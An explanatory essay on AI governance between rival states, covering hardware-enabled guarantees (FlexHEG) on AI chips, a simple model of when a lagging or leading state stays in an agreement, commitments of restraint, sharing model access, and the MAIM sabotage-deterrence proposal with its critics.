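A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, is a second processor that sits in a tamper-resistant case with an AI chip and monitors the chip. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes two ways to use it. In an inspection agreement, the processor only produces trustworthy reports about the chip's work. In a rule-based agreement, it also blocks forbidden work, such as training a model above the ceiling, and accepts new rules only if every major government has signed them with a cryptographic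 key.

Aarne and Petrie model two states that must decide whether to stay in an agreement. Each values the agreement at 1. Winning an AI race is worth W, and losing it is worth nothing. If they race, there is a probability p of a catastrophe that is also worth nothing to either side, such as a war or AI that nobody can control. A state that breaks out first, and avoids catastrophe, wins with probability q. It stays in the agreement as long as:

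W(1 − p)q < 1

If W is 1.5 and p is 10%, the agreement holds as long as breaking out first gives a state less than a 74% chance of winning. That threshold is probably a little too high, because the model gives losing the race the same value as a catastrophe. If losing were worth 0.3, the threshold would fall to 68%.

The same formula shows how a laggard's choice changes as it catches up. The chances of winning below are invented.

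| Laggard's position | Its chance of winning if it breaks out | Value of breaking out at 10% risk of catastrophe | Value at 20% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behind | 20% | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| At parity | 60% | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Ahead | 80% | 1.08 | 0.96 |

An equal agreement is worth 1 to the laggard, so the laggard stays in it when the two sides are level. If it sees only a 10% risk of catastrophe, it leaves once it is ahead. If the leader instead used its early advantage to obtain terms worth only 0.75 to the laggard, the laggard would still sign, because racing from behind is worth even less. But at a 10% risk, it would leave once it caught up.

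The leader faces a similar choice at signing. With an 80% chance of winning, it would sign an equal agreement only if it put the risk of catastrophe above about 17%. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the laggard could then offer concessions to get the leader to sign. Those concessions could later give the laggard a reason to leave, so convincing both governments that racing is dangerous would help the agreement more than bargaining over its terms.

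Under an agreement that relies on inspection alone, both countries would keep chips that can run anything, so either could suddenly switch them to forbidden training. Rules built into the chips would prevent this. Even so, Aarne and Petrie think an inspection agreement would probably be more stable, because a country that detected a breach could respond immediately. With built-in rules, a country that found a way around them could race alone while its rival's chips still obeyed them. Inspection would not be the more stable option for a technology so powerful that a few hours of cheating could bring a decisive advantage.

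This reasoning works best when the two sides are at parity. The weaker side starts from behind even if it responds immediately, so the freedom to respond protects it less than it protects the leader.

### Objections to hardware locks

The world already has many AI chips without locks. About 1,600 H100s could reach the Scher draft's upper training limit in a week, by its figures. Aarne and Petrie propose registering existing chips and recalling some to add the new processor, but they accept that nobody could prove there are no secret government data centres. New chips would soon outnumber the old ones, though better algorithms would let the old ones do more.

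The United States could require locks on Nvidia's chips, but not on the chips China makes for itself. Ansari warns that hardware controls depend on a few companies making nearly all advanced chips, and that this may not last. Locks on imported American chips would therefore constrain China less as it caught up. If China fitted locks in its own factories, they could keep working after it caught up, but only as long as it continued to consent. Either country could leave the agreement by making chips without locks again, though this would take long enough for the other to react.

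Each side also has to trust whoever makes the lock. People have long suspected the US National Security Agency of planting weaknesses in encryption standards, and a hidden flaw in a chip could be harder to spot. Aarne and Petrie suggest sending all data through two security processors, one from each side, so that neither country could use a secret weakness alone. Inspectors could also take apart one chip in every thousand, which would give them a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 altered chips. Cankaya and colleagues avoid the problem with a design that doesn't need a processor both sides trust.

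The power to switch chips off would cause a political dispute even if the engineering worked. Ansari expects countries that import chips to resist giving a few chip-producing states that power. A government could also cheat by secretly freeing its own chips and then refusing to sign the next set of rules, so that everyone else's chips locked when the old rules expired. To prevent this, Aarne and Petrie would let some of the governments extend the old rules without the others.

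### Can the leader promise restraint?

A lagging state may worry less about cheating than about what the leader will do with its AI. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use overwhelmingly powerful AI to threaten their survival. This is a commitment problem because, by the time the promise mattered, the US government would have far more power and perhaps a different president.

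If an aggressive government would gain 100 from dominating its rivals and lose 20 in reputation by breaking its word, it would break its word. Spending money in advance to show good faith wouldn't help, because the money would be gone whatever the government did later. An aggressive government would spend it too, then wait. A deposit of 90 that it would forfeit by attacking could work, because it would then lose 110 by breaking its word, more than the 100 it would gain.

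Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its chips in a country it does not control, as a deposit, and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. But a country that AI had made enormously rich might not care about the loss, and one strong enough to dominate its rivals might be able to take the chips back.

Some limits on weapons are more believable than others. A missile that shuts down when it crosses a certain border only has to detect its location, while a weapon that fires only after an enemy attack has to determine who started the war, and both sides would try to fool it. A guarantee that American AI will refuse to help with domination is less believable still. Developers can't yet make models refuse reliably, and rivals would need proof that no secret model exists and that no later model would behave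 differently.

Patell and Guest also propose steps the United States could take soon. It could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI models should behave, give Congress more control over first strikes, and appoint officials with a record of restraint. No single step would persuade a worried rival, and even all of them together would probably fail to reassure one that was certain the United States would gain a decisive advantage and want to use it. A rival that doubted either point might need much less reassurance.

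Promises of restraint may also need to last only until the rival catches up, so they suit a lead of months better than one that keeps growing. If China moved ahead, it would have to provide the reassurance. Patell and Guest leave open how their ideas would apply to other countries.

### Sharing the benefits

Besides easing the laggard's fears through restraint, the leader can provide benefits that the laggard would lose by breaking the agreement. In Spaniel's theory, a deal lasts as long as the leader keeps providing them. For AI, the benefit could be access to the leader's best models. Aarne and Petrie suggest running these models on locked chips in the laggard's own data centres. The locks would stop the laggard from copying the weights or removing safeguards. The leader could not take the model back or see how the laggard used it, but could still charge a market price.

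A model that the leader can't take back is a safer benefit for the laggard, but it gives the laggard no further reason to comply. Access to the next model does give it a reason, because the leader can withhold that access. Keeping the laggard's queries private also has a drawback, because the leader couldn't see whether the laggard was training its own models on the answers.

Access to the leader's models would become a weaker incentive to comply as the laggard's own models improved, just when breaking out of the agreement became more attractive. At parity, access to chips or joint safety research might matter more. If the laggard moved ahead, the former leader would ask it for access instead.

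The two sides would also want different things at the start. Aarne and Petrie expect the leader to prefer a promise not to threaten anyone, because it could then keep its lead. The laggard would prefer a guarantee that preserves the balance of power, and it has reason to insist on one early, while its military and economic strength still gives it leverage.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one country came close to building AI that would let it dominate the others, its rivals would disable the project. They could begin with covert sabotage or cyberattacks and bomb data centres only as a last resort. The proposal relies on this threat to deter countries from trying. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defends it by arguing that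 no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its lead in AI into a permanent advantage.

Critics doubt that the threat would work as nuclear deterrence does. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* argues that the proposal lacks a clear line that countries could see a rival cross, and questions whether sabotage could stop progress. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, adds that a victim might not know who had attacked it or might be unable to retaliate. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that Hendrycks and his co-authors underestimate how hard it is to see a rival's progress. A government that can't see how far its rival has got might strike too late, or attack a harmless project.

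Better security for AI projects could make the situation more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if these projects became very hard to hack or sabotage, the only remaining threat would be a missile strike. Each government would then have to decide whether an AI project was worth a war.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says a stable standoff requires each side to know enough about the other's work and be able to sabotage it. The side that is behind can therefore threaten sabotage without equally good AI, provided it has good intelligence on the leader's work, a way to damage the leader's data centres, and a willingness to risk retaliation. China has missiles whatever happens in AI, but its cyberattacks might stop working if American AI became much better at defence. If the two countries were level, both could threaten sabotage, and if China moved ahead, the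 United States would have to rely on that threat.

Deterrence also makes inspection harder to accept, because saboteurs could use the inspectors' list of data centres to choose targets. Aarne and Petrie describe a milder form of deterrence in which each side could switch off much of the other's computing by refusing to renew its chips' licences. That would give the weaker side leverage without missiles, but both countries would need chips with these locks, and the leader would have to accept the weaker side's veto while it was still ahead.

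The table applies each mechanism to the three stages of the gap.

| Mechanism | Laggard behind | Parity | Laggard ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site visits, interviews and whistleblowers | Usable now, but the leader risks losing its secrets | Similar risks for both, though cheating is faster | The former laggard has more to hide |
| Hashes of data-centre traffic | Protect the leader's models; can't find hidden sites | Work equally well for both | Protect the former laggard's models |
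| Locked chips | Strongest while the laggard needs the leader's chips, but probably not ready for years | Depend on the laggard fitting locks to its own chips | The former leader has to trust the laggard's chips |
| Promises of restraint | Most needed, and hardest to believe if the lead is large | Less needed | The former laggard has to make them |
| Shared access to models | Valuable to the laggard | Worth less; chips or joint research may replace it | The former leader wants access |
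| Threatened sabotage | Works only if the laggard can see and damage the leader's projects | Both can threaten, with a high risk of misjudgement | The former leader makes the threat |
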